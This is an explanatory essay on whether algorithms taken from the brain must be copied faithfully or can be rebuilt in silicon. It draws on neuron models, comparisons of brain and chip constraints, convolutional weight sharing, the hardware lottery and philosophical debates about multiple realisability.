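# Must an algorithm taken from the brain be copied faithfully, or can it be rebuilt in silicon under different constraints?

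## Brains, algorithms and chips: the background

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, began as a simplified model of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a simple threshold device. Later designers linked many such devices with adjustable connections and left out nearly everything else about the cell. Neuroscientists have since learned much more about how brains remember, plan and navigate, and some of it looks useful for building machines. But the brain's methods evolved in living tissue, where signals are slow, connections fail at random and energy is scarce. Some features of those methods may exist only to cope with these conditions. Silicon is a different substrate (the material a computation runs in) and has its own constraints.

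### Nerve cells and artificial units

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and the cell body combines them. A long fibre called the axon carries the result away as spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses that can travel long distances without fading. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse. A spike that arrives there may release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. A stronger synapse changes the voltage more, and learning consists largely of changes in synaptic strength.

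A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Many models treat this rate as the neuron's entire signal, but spike timing can also carry information. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural models, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) note that some cortical neurons reproduce the same spike times when a stimulus is repeated.

The most common simple model that keeps the spike is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

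τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I

When V reaches a threshold V_th, the neuron spikes and V drops to a reset value V_reset.

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, E its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest at a pace that the time constant τ fixes. The second is the input. Under a steady current the voltage climbs toward E + R I. If that ceiling lies below the threshold, the neuron stays silent for ever. If it lies above, the neuron fires at regular intervals of

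T = τ ln[(E + R I − V_reset) / (E + R I − V_th)]

so a stronger current means a shorter wait and a higher firing rate, 1/T.

The unit in an artificial network is simpler still:

y = f(w·x + b)

The unit multiplies each number in its input list x by a weight, the counterpart of a synapse's strength, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An artificial network is a large number of these units, usually arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights, nearly always by backpropagation, which sends error signals backward through the network.

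One can read y as a firing rate and f as a stand-in for the curve that relates current to 1/T. The artificial unit's formula leaves out time, the spike and the reset. In the integrate-and-fire neuron, voltage takes time to leak away, so two inputs that arrive together may make it fire when the same two inputs a tenth of a second apart would not, because the effect of the first would have mostly faded. The artificial unit's formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. Both equations also describe a point neuron, which sums its inputs and has none of a real cell's shape or chemistry. Real dendrites do more than add their inputs. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the branches of a large cortical neuron process their inputs locally before anything reaches the cell body, which makes a single cell capable of more than either formula allows.

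### Three levels of description

Whether such an omission matters depends on what the model is for. Neuroscientists use a distinction here that David Marr made famous, between the problem a system solves (which Marr called the "computational" level), the algorithm by which it solves it, and the implementation, the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) defines an algorithm as a set of steps that solves a problem by manipulating data in a particular format, so the format is as much a part of the algorithm as the steps are.

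Suppose a teacher's problem is to put three hundred exam papers in alphabetical order. One algorithm is to insert each paper, one at a time, into its place in a growing pile. Another is to deal the papers into twenty-six heaps by first letter and then order each heap. The implementation is a pair of hands and a table, though a computer could follow either algorithm using names in its memory.

So several algorithms can solve the same problem, and an algorithm can be implemented in several ways. But the levels still affect each other. If the teacher's desk is too small for twenty-six heaps, the second algorithm won't work. The small desk is a constraint, meaning a limit of the substrate that rules out some algorithms or makes them inefficient. The desk's colour isn't a constraint, and neither is its sturdiness, which the teacher needs whichever algorithm is used. Whittington and Dorrell make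 the same distinction for computers. The chip depends on how the manufacturer treats the silicon, but that treatment doesn't restrict the choice of algorithm, whereas finite memory does.

Changing the substrate can also change which representation is practical. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, estimates that a computer can sort a thousand-item list in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. Slow neurons explain only part of this gap. Most of it arises because the person sorts using conscious perception and deliberate movement, while the computer works on a compact code. The comparison is a reason not to assume that a machine needs as many resources as a brain for the same task.

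### Degrees of faithfulness

"Copying the brain" can mean quite different things. The strictest version is emulation, which copies a particular brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation needs at least a connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections) and probably a lot of information about how each connection behaves. Sandberg thinks people might want one either because nobody has found another way to build an intelligent machine or because they want that particular brain, with its individual character.

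A reimplementation is a new system that carries out the brain's algorithm, or its main principle, with different parts. Inspiration is a looser connection, where a fact about the brain gave the designer an idea but didn't otherwise shape the design. Al Mubasher and Awad use a similar boundary. They count a model as grounded in neuroscience only if the biology constrains its design, and an analogy isn't enough.

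One can place a project on this scale by asking which discoveries about the brain would force its builders to change it. Almost any discovery about the copied brain might require changes to an emulation, but only a discovery about the algorithm would require changes to a reimplementation. A loosely inspired system can keep working even after neuroscientists have abandoned the theory that suggested it.

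The same system can be at different points on the scale for different features. Some networks compute with spiking integrate-and-fire neurons but learn their weights through a variant of backpropagation that no one has found in brain tissue. Al Mubasher and Awad therefore separately grade how a model runs and how it learns, which is more informative than a single label.

### How tissue and silicon differ

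The simplest difference between brains and chips is speed. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put neurons' sustained firing rates almost always well below 100 spikes per second, while Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, put processor clocks at a few billion cycles per second. The clock rate is tens of millions of times higher, but this ratio overstates the chip's advantage, because a brain has around 100 billion neurons, with thousands of synapses each, all working at once.

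The whole brain uses about 20 watts. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that a single Nvidia B200, a processor for large AI models, draws up to 1,000 watts, and the largest models need many such chips. The brain's limited power supply restricts how often its neurons can fire. Sandberg cites an estimate that an average above roughly three spikes per second per neuron would require more power than the brain has available.

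The precision of a connection is harder to establish. Researchers usually estimate it from synapse size, since bigger synapses are stronger. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so a difference in their sizes shows how loosely the tissue controls strength. Across 17 pairs, some from two further animals, the standard deviation within a pair was typically only about 8% of the pair's mean. Sizes overall spanned a factor of 60, a range that fits about 26 distinguishable steps, or 4.7 bits per synapse (2 to the power 4.7 is about 26).

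The number depends on how far apart two sizes must be to count as distinct. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the hippocampal data with a different method and found 24 ± 5 sizes, or between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. A broader analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found only 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or four to ten states. A fair reading is somewhere between two and five bits, though all of these estimates rely on inferring synaptic strength from anatomy.

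Chips commonly hold a weight in 16 bits, but Patel and Singh report that engineers can compress the weights of a trained language model to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Brains and chips may therefore be closer in stored precision than their formats suggest.

The brain needs many spikes to read a synapse's stored value precisely. When a spike arrives, the synapse releases neurotransmitter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and Rusakov and colleagues put the probability in living animals toward the low end. Bartol and colleagues calculated that at a probability of 0.2, a synapse would need about 580 spikes before the average was as precise as the synapse's size, which takes almost ten minutes at one spike per second. A digital chip reads back the same number every time, barring faults. But some of the brain's noise may not be a defect. Rusakov and colleagues note that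 release probabilities in this range deliver the most information per release, which matters if each release uses energy.

Much of the brain's volume is wiring. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, estimate that white matter, the tissue made mostly of long-range axons, takes up about 60% of it; *Making BREAD*, a review of brain-inspired design, says about half. Levy and Calvert (2021) compare the energy used for communication and computation in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. The abstract of its preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 watts for computation. Shorter wires would save material, but Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, argue that cortical wiring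 is a compromise between limiting the resources needed to build axons and limiting the delay in getting signals through them.

The last difference, and perhaps the most consequential, is whether what a system has learned can be copied. A trained digital network is a list of numbers, and anyone with the file can load it onto a thousand identical chips. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) contrasts this with networks that exploit the physics of analog hardware, where manufacturing leaves each device slightly different. Learning can compensate for one device's quirks, but the result then fits only that device and is lost with it. The review calls such computation "mortal". A brain is the extreme case, because no known procedure reads out its synapses, and another brain would have different cells to write them into.

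| Property | Brain | Digital AI chip | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling speed | Sustained firing almost always well below 100 spikes per second; rare short bursts near 1,000 | A few billion clock cycles per second | Rusakov and colleagues; Ulmann and colleagues |
| Power | About 20 watts for the whole organ | 700 watts (Nvidia H100) to 1,000 watts (B200) for one chip | Sandberg; Patel and Singh |
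| Precision of a connection | 4.7 bits; 4.1 to 4.59 bits; 1.9 to 3.4 bits | Commonly 16 bits; 3 or 4 after compression | Bartol and colleagues; Samavat and colleagues; *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*; Patel and Singh |
| Noise | A spike releases neurotransmitter with probability 0.2 to 0.8 | Same value on every read, barring faults | Rusakov and colleagues |
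| Wiring cost | White matter fills half the brain or more; communication takes 35 times the energy of computation in the cortex | Fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times the energy of adding them | Wu and colleagues; *Making BREAD*; Levy and Calvert |
| Distance from memory to processing | None: the synapse holds the strength and applies it | Memory and processor are physically separate | Samavat and colleagues; Ulmann and colleagues |
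| Copying learned contents | No known method | Exact and cheap | *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* |

Silicon has physical limits too. Clock speeds have barely risen in twenty years because doubling the speed more than doubles the power, all of which the chip must shed as heat. Moving data is a bigger problem because it takes far more energy than arithmetic. Wu and colleagues quote about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory. Patel and Singh get a ratio closer to a thousand, but they compare a memory access with a more energy-intensive kind of arithmetic on an older chip process.

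We can calculate the effect on a language model from Patel and Singh's specifications. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each occupies 140 gigabytes. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, the chip must load every weight. A B200 moves 8 terabytes per second, so the transfer takes about 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight, would take about 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. With a single user, the processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Serving many users together helps because the chip can use each transfer of the weights for all of them.

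Memory bandwidth is not catching up with processor speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid this problem by keeping all the memory on the chip, but language models became too large to fit and both companies had to add external memory.

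These limits favour some algorithms over others. Current chips do best with large, regular blocks of arithmetic that reuse each number many times once it has been fetched from memory. Al Mubasher and Awad observe that sparse, irregular, local updates, which suit a brain that stores its memory at the synapse, tend to run poorly on them. Moving an algorithm from the brain to silicon therefore replaces one set of constraints with another. Which of its features must be kept for the algorithm to work, and which are there only because neurons are cells?

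## The argument that biological limits can be left behind

The case for leaving out parts of the brain's design has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain's abilities come from an algorithm that one can describe without mentioning the cells that run it.
2. Some features of that algorithm exist only because of the limits of cells.
3. Silicon doesn't have those limits.
4. So an engineer who rebuilds the algorithm in silicon can leave those features out without loss, and perhaps with some gain.

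Premise 1 is partly philosophical, since some people deny that a computation can be separated from the matter that runs it. Premise 2 is empirical and could hold for some features but not others. The evidence comes mostly from removal tests, which take a feature out of a system and measure what is lost. Researchers have run these tests on spikes, learning rules and the inner detail of neurons. Premise 3 depends on comparisons between tissue and chips, which support it well for speed and copying but much less for energy.

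The word "only" in premise 2 matters because a feature that first arose to cope with a limit may have since acquired other uses. For example, if the rest of the brain has come to depend on the randomness of its synapses, perhaps to try out alternatives, a silicon version without that randomness would lose something.

### Hassabis, Byrnes and Laydevant

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, holds a moderate version of the view. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They want to learn about the upper two of Marr's levels, the problem and the algorithm, and consider the implementation less relevant. They contrast this approach with the Blue Brain Project and neuromorphic computing, which both try to mimic the specifics of neural circuits.

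They still think the brain is worth studying, because the space of possible designs is vast, probably very few of them work, and the brain is the only existing proof that any do. They also think neuroscience can validate methods that engineers already have. If a method performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, it probably deserves more effort. That inference is weaker if premise 2 is true, because the brain might use the method only to get around some limit of its cells.

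Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a bolder claim in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He first concedes that parts of the brain may be incomprehensible for all practical purposes. He cites a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by artificial evolution on a reprogrammable chip. It used just 37 logic gates to do a job that seemed to need more, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, apparently because it exploited stray electromagnetic effects. Neurons have many more side effects than logic gates, and natural selection could have used any of them.

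Byrnes's biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Neuroscientists have its connectome and have studied it for decades, yet still can't fully explain how it works. (Byrnes takes this from a book on the history of brain science and hasn't checked the original papers.) But the cluster produces a rhythm, and Byrnes can write a rhythm generator "in one line of Python".

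The general claim is that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. Byrnes reasons that a circuit is useful only if it exploits some regularity in the animal's world, so its usefulness should be explainable in terms of that regularity, however tangled the mechanism. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, on the view that it learns a predictive model and uses it to choose rewarding actions. If so, anything that helps the neocortex must do so by improving its predictions, its searches or something similar.

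Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which on this account contain the instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, in which case there would be no tidy reason for it and no simple specification of what it computes. Byrnes therefore concludes that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the entire nervous system of a microscopic worm. Human intelligence is a known list of abilities, whereas understanding the worm would require knowing which of its countless quirks help it survive.

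The ganglion is a convenient example, though, because everyone already knew that it produces a rhythm. For memory or planning, working out precisely what the circuit does could take most of the effort. Still, the example shows that a complicated mechanism doesn't imply a complicated function.

Byrnes also raises the possibility that an algorithm taken from the brain could work better in silicon. A fast serial processor can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the other way round. The brain is slow and parallel, so if some step in its algorithm would work better as a rapid sequence of operations, evolution could not have implemented it that way.

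In *The hardware is the software*, the engineering physicists Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) imagine a planet whose inhabitants, the Lasans, evolved to produce and detect laser light. Light carries information over long distances far more efficiently than nerve fibres do, so a Lasan brain wouldn't have to economise on long connections as ours does, and Lasans might even communicate directly with the light that carries their thoughts. But their intelligence would still have evolved for the same purpose as ours, which the physicists take to be predicting the future in order to move through a changing world.

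Laydevant and colleagues call a principle that humans and Lasans would share "physics-agnostic". They want neuroscientists to identify such principles, because those are the ones engineers can adapt to any hardware. Their examples of brain-like ideas that have already succeeded in AI are all of this high-level kind, such as large networks of simple units and learning by predicting what comes next. They add that they don't know whether the inventors actually got these ideas from neuroscience.

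Laydevant and colleagues think that some principles can move to new hardware but that the details have to be reworked for the new material, although their title might suggest that they reject premise 1, since an algorithm that is inseparable from its hardware can't move anywhere. The silicon retina, an early neuromorphic device, is their example of doing this well. The eye responds to the logarithm of brightness, and transistors can naturally produce a logarithmic response, so the designers had to add almost nothing to get the same behaviour. Laydevant and colleagues contrast this with neuromorphic chips that force transistors to imitate idealised neurons, often with complicated circuits that lose the efficiency the designers wanted.

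### Aeroplanes and birds

People who doubt that machines must resemble brains often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. An essay from the University of Houston argues that copying birds kept humans on the ground for a long time. Most early designs were ornithopters, machines with flapping wings, and a wing that both lifts and propels is very hard to make. An aeroplane uses a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust. So a machine can fly without doing everything a bird does, and some of what it leaves out would have hindered it.

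But the Wright brothers also kept a principle of bird flight, using unequal lift to turn. Otto Lilienthal, an earlier pioneer, had steered gliders by shifting his body, which worked only for aircraft of a certain size and weight. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, much as birds do. Changing the angle of the wings on one side increases the lift there, so that side rises and the aircraft turns (Smithsonian Magazine, 2020). Later aircraft kept the principle but used hinged flaps instead of twisting wings.

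The Wrights knew which features of birds to keep because they had a theory of lift. The essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, which argues that planes owe a great deal to birds, notes that the brothers developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. A wind tunnel measures the lift on any shape, whether or not it resembles a bird's wing. Without a theory of lift, flapping would have seemed at least as important as wing shape, since all flying birds flap. Gliding birds were a clue that it wasn't, but only to someone already thinking of lift and propulsion as separate problems.

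We therefore can't use the analogy to decide which features of the brain to drop. It shows that some features of a natural design may be unnecessary, which hardly anyone disputes. It looks persuasive because we now know how wings work, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of intelligence as a whole. Byrnes and Laydevant both give prediction a central role, but an engineer who knows that a system must predict still doesn't know whether it needs spikes. Researchers better understand the shared principle behind some narrower abilities, and vision is the best-known example.

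### The convolutional network

A convolutional network is an artificial network, used mostly for images, that applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in its input. Its history goes back to *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962), a study of the responses of single cells in the part of the cortex that first receives visual signals. Each cell has a receptive field, the region of the visual scene that affects it.

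*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) summarises Hubel and Wiesel's findings. "Simple" cells respond to a bar of light or dark at a particular angle and place. "Complex" cells also prefer a particular angle but respond equally well to a bar in any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

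*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned this into a working model. The model alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features, with layers of C-cells, which respond if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells does. The S-cells are arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane detect the same feature at different positions. To keep them alike during learning, the program picks the most active cell in a plane, strengthens its connections, and copies the changes to every other cell in the plane.

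Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses stay matched in this way or what mechanism could make them. The paper's best evidence was that when surgeons remove half of the brain area that receives a fish's or amphibian's visual signals, the nerve fibres from the eye regrow into an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. This shows that tissue can coordinate the positions of many connections, but not that it can keep their strengths equal.

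Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the shared connections but replaced Fukushima's learning rule with backpropagation. Their network misread 3.4% of its test digits, which came mostly from handwritten US zip codes. They justified the sharing on the grounds that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, which is true whether an animal or a computer is processing the image.

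Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, give the mathematics for a one-dimensional image. In a network without sharing, the output of unit i is

z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

where x_j is the brightness of pixel j and w_ij is the weight from that pixel to that unit. In a convolutional network it is

z_i = Σ_j w_(i−j) x_j

so the weight depends only on the distance and direction from the pixel to the unit. Every unit then has the same weights, moved along to its own position. In both versions one can make the receptive fields local by setting the weights to zero for distant pixels.

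The digit network's input is a 28 by 28 grid of pixels, including a blank border. Its first layer has four maps of 24 by 24 units. Each of the 576 units in a map looks at a 5 by 5 patch, so it needs 25 weights plus the constant b, or 26 numbers. A unit that looked at the whole grid would need 785.

| How one map is wired | Numbers per unit | Numbers to learn for the map |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole grid | 785 | 452,160 |
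| Every unit sees one patch and has its own weights | 26 | 14,976 |
| Every unit sees one patch and all share the same weights | 26 | 26 |

The four maps together would need about 1.8 million parameters if fully connected, 59,904 with local wiring, and 104 with both local wiring and sharing. The complete network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters to learn. *Learning in the Machine* (Ott, Linstead and colleagues, 2019) states that local wiring saves at least as many parameters as sharing does. In a single map, local wiring removes far more parameters (437,184 against 14,950), but sharing makes the larger proportional cut, by a factor of 576 against about 30.

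Sharing weights saves memory and training examples, because the network can learn an edge detector once from edges anywhere in the picture. Without sharing, each position has to learn from whatever appears there. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since each unit still multiplies 25 pixels by 25 weights, whether or not its neighbours use the same ones.

The cortex has local receptive fields, but as far as anyone knows it can't make them share weights. A synapse changes in response to signals that reach it and has no access to the strength of a synapse elsewhere. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, write that precise sharing between neurons has "no empirical support", and *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) still reports no known mechanism for carrying weights from one place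 to another. A digital computer can share weights by storing the 26 numbers once and reading them for every unit.

Pogodin and colleagues tested how much accuracy a network loses under the cortex's inability to share weights. They trained the same architecture with and without sharing on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. The convolutional version, which shares weights, classified 63.5% of the test photographs correctly, and the version with separate weights classified 46.7%. These are single runs of a fairly small network, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

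Ott and colleagues judge separate weights more favourably. They trained networks on images shifted by random amounts, reasoning that an animal gets such examples naturally as objects move across its field of view. On handwritten digits, the two kinds of network scored almost the same, 99.2% without sharing and 99.3% with it. Ott and colleagues conclude that sharing is convenient but not necessary. On small colour photographs, though, a gap persisted, with best scores of 73.2% without sharing and 77.4% with it.

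The cortex may approximate weight sharing by other means. Pogodin and colleagues propose a sleep-like phase in which sideways connections give groups of neurons identical input, and a local learning rule pulls their weights toward the group's average. A phase after every batch of 256 images raised the ImageNet score from 46.7% to 61.7%, though they concede this is too frequent to be realistic sleep. With a phase every hundred batches, the score was 54.5%. In these large experiments they set the weights directly to the average, because they had shown in smaller simulations that the rule gets close to it. The cortex does have sideways connections between neurons with similar preferences, but that is far from evidence that they equalise weights.

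The convolutional network supports the argument fairly well. Its designers kept the local receptive fields, the pooling of nearby detectors and the stack of layers. They dropped the requirement that each position learn its own weights, which looks like a consequence of storing every weight in a separate synapse, and accuracy improved. They could do this because they understood what the detectors were for. Pogodin and colleagues note that vision transformers, a newer design, also cut an image into patches and apply the same weights to each.

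The example also shows that premise 3 is inaccurate. Ott and colleagues argue that exact sharing is difficult in any physical network, whether carbon or silicon, in which each connection is a separate object. A neuromorphic chip that stores every weight in its own analog device would have much the same problem as the cortex. Digital memory, rather than silicon itself, allows weights to be shared freely.

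### The hardware lottery

Chips favour some algorithms over others, so an algorithm's success isn't always a sign of merit. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation and the convolutional network, but deep networks were not widely accepted until about two decades later. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks require because their access to memory was slow. Le Cun and colleagues needed about three days to train their small digit reader. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for games and animation, turned out to be good at this arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor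 cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

Ideas that don't suit the graphics processor are now at a disadvantage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were meant to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, including their trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Hooker also notes that brains learn through decentralised local updates, whereas deep networks rely on global ones, and suggests that the next advance may need a different combination of algorithm and hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips optimised for transformers, the standard design for language models, may hold back text diffusion, an alternative that might be better in the long run.

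*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would help create a market for it. But Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years of work, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that already have a market.

This weakens a common argument for premise 2, which infers that most of the brain's features are incidental because today's AI systems work without them. The success of these systems does show that a machine can do the same tasks without those features. But engineers would have abandoned a feature that runs badly on graphics processors whether or not it was useful, so its absence from successful systems is weak evidence of what it could do on a chip that suited it. Hooker acknowledges that the lottery thesis is hard to test, because nobody can rerun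 the history of computing with different chips.

Weight sharing is less open to this doubt than most features. It suits digital chips very well, since they can fetch a few weights and reuse them hundreds of times, and that surely helped it spread. But the ImageNet comparison measured accuracy, not speed, and both networks did the same arithmetic on each image. The gap of 17 percentage points would therefore have remained even on a chip that ran separate weights just as fast.

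## Whether a computation can be separated from the matter that runs it

The argument for leaving biology behind fails at premise 1 if nobody can describe the brain's algorithm separately from the cells that run it. Philosophers have debated a closely related claim since the 1960s, called multiple realisability, that the same kind of mental state can occur in systems made of very different materials.

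### One function, many materials

In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which depends on how a system works and not on what it's made of. A table could specify this state by listing, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each action. Putnam was arguing against philosophers who thought that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one particular physical and chemical state, every animal that feels pain would have to share it, from humans to octopuses, although their nervous systems differ greatly. Putnam thought this very unlikely. The view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects became known as functionalism.

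Jerry Fodor, Putnam's former student, extended the argument to sciences such as psychology and economics, which group things by what they do, so their laws needn't correspond to any laws about materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Somebody in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9 and then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1. We can predict this from what the person saw, knows and wants. A description of the nerve impulses and muscle contractions would miss the general rule, because people learn the emergency number in many ways and the physical events differ each time.

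William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that the usual argument finds a mismatch between mind and brain only because it describes minds loosely and brains in detail. In loose terms, a person and an octopus can both be in pain, but their brains also have a lot in common. In more detailed terms, their brains differ, but so does the pain each feels.

Lawrence Shapiro similarly argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't two ways of removing a cork, since the metal makes no difference to how they do it. Two devices that work in different ways may have little in common except that they remove corks, and nobody could build an interesting science around that. Shapiro and Thomas Polger therefore accept multiple realisation only where two systems do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, which they think is much rarer than philosophers suppose. In one experiment,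 researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but worse than ordinary ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro don't count this as the same function in different tissue.

Ken Aizawa replies that a difference in one property can offset a difference in another and leave the result exactly the same. In the integrate-and-fire neuron, for example, if the time constant τ stays fixed, the firing rate depends on the resistance R and the current I only through their product. A cell with twice the resistance and half the current therefore fires at the same rate. Mazviita Chirimuuta adds that living things constantly keep their functions steady while their parts change, something Polger and Shapiro's test may be too strict to recognise.

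An engineer can accept Shapiro's uninteresting groups, just as someone who wants a kitchen without mice doesn't mind if two traps have nothing in common except that they catch mice. But the looser the description of the function, the less of the brain's method a machine has to share. Laydevant and colleagues mention Deep Blue, the chess computer, which used special-purpose chips and an algorithm that wasn't particularly brain-like to compete with humans. From this we can conclude that chess doesn't require neurons, but not whether the brain's own way of playing chess would run on a chip. Premise 1 concerns a description more detailed than "plays chess" but less detailed than a list of cells.

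In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) think that a popular argument confuses two meanings of "abstract". The argument is that brains compute and computations can run on anything, so the brain's computations can run on anything. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is abstract in the way that numbers are, and it has unlimited memory, which no physical object has. A description of a brain is abstract only because it leaves out details. Physicists also leave out details when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, but they don't treat this as evidence about what else could roll the same way.

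The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has a more careful version. He calls a computation "medium-independent", meaning that it responds only to differences along some dimension, such as high and low, whatever physical quantity carries them. Catching mice isn't medium-independent, because any mousetrap has to handle mice. Polger and Shapiro reply that Piccinini defines medium independence in terms of multiple realisability, so calling the brain's processes computations in this sense assumes what was to be proved. I think they're right that the definition can't settle the matter. We have to study neurons to learn whether they respond only to differences like high and low, or depend on specific physical things as a mousetrap depends on mice.

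### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In 1980 Pylyshyn described a thought experiment that seems to answer this question, and the philosopher David Chalmers later developed it in detail. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they and everything further along behave as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one. If no replacement changes anything outside the chip, you end up with a silicon brain that does everything the old one did. Pylyshyn thought you would probably "keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". Nobody has come close to doing this, though experimenters have wired electronic neurons into small living circuits.

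The reasoning works if the chip matches the neuron's inputs and outputs, which seems feasible if those are just spikes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that they include much more. Nitric oxide affects neurons and spreads through tissue without a synapse. ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, release chemicals that influence neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. A chip that only sent and received spikes could not take part in any of these exchanges.

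A neuron also changes itself, and Cao counts these internal changes as a kind of output because they alter how the cell will respond next time. The chip would therefore need to learn and adjust its own sensitivity as the neuron would have. It would also have to be fast enough, since a late response may be useless. Cao doubts that simulation can meet these demands, because simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Even if computers are universal in theory, a simulation can be physically impossible in the time and space available.

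Cao concludes that a brain's function restricts what it can be made of. A green brain may be impossible, even though colour plays no part in how brains work, because there is probably no set of green materials from which one could build a working duplicate. It may be impossible to build one from silicon too. Cao claims only that nothing very different from a neuron could do everything a neuron does, not that living tissue has some special extra quality.

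Her objection is strongest against the gradual procedure. The first chip would sit among living cells and have to release and detect real nitric oxide, because its neighbours respond to the gas. In a brain built entirely of chips, one chip could send another a single number representing the concentration. A reimplementation would have to preserve any important information the gas carries, but it wouldn't need the gas. The computation needed to simulate proteins is a problem only if individual molecules matter, and representing a concentration doesn't require tracking them.

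Peter Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao's influence, reaches a similar conclusion from metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell maintains itself. He explains in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that this chemistry takes place in water at a scale of nanometres, where matter behaves unlike everyday objects. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times per second. The working parts of a cell are subject to forces much stronger than any they can exert, and they work by nudging random motion in useful directions. In a living system, this activity is mixed up with information processing. Neurons change a little whenever they are active, which engineers try hard to prevent in chips.

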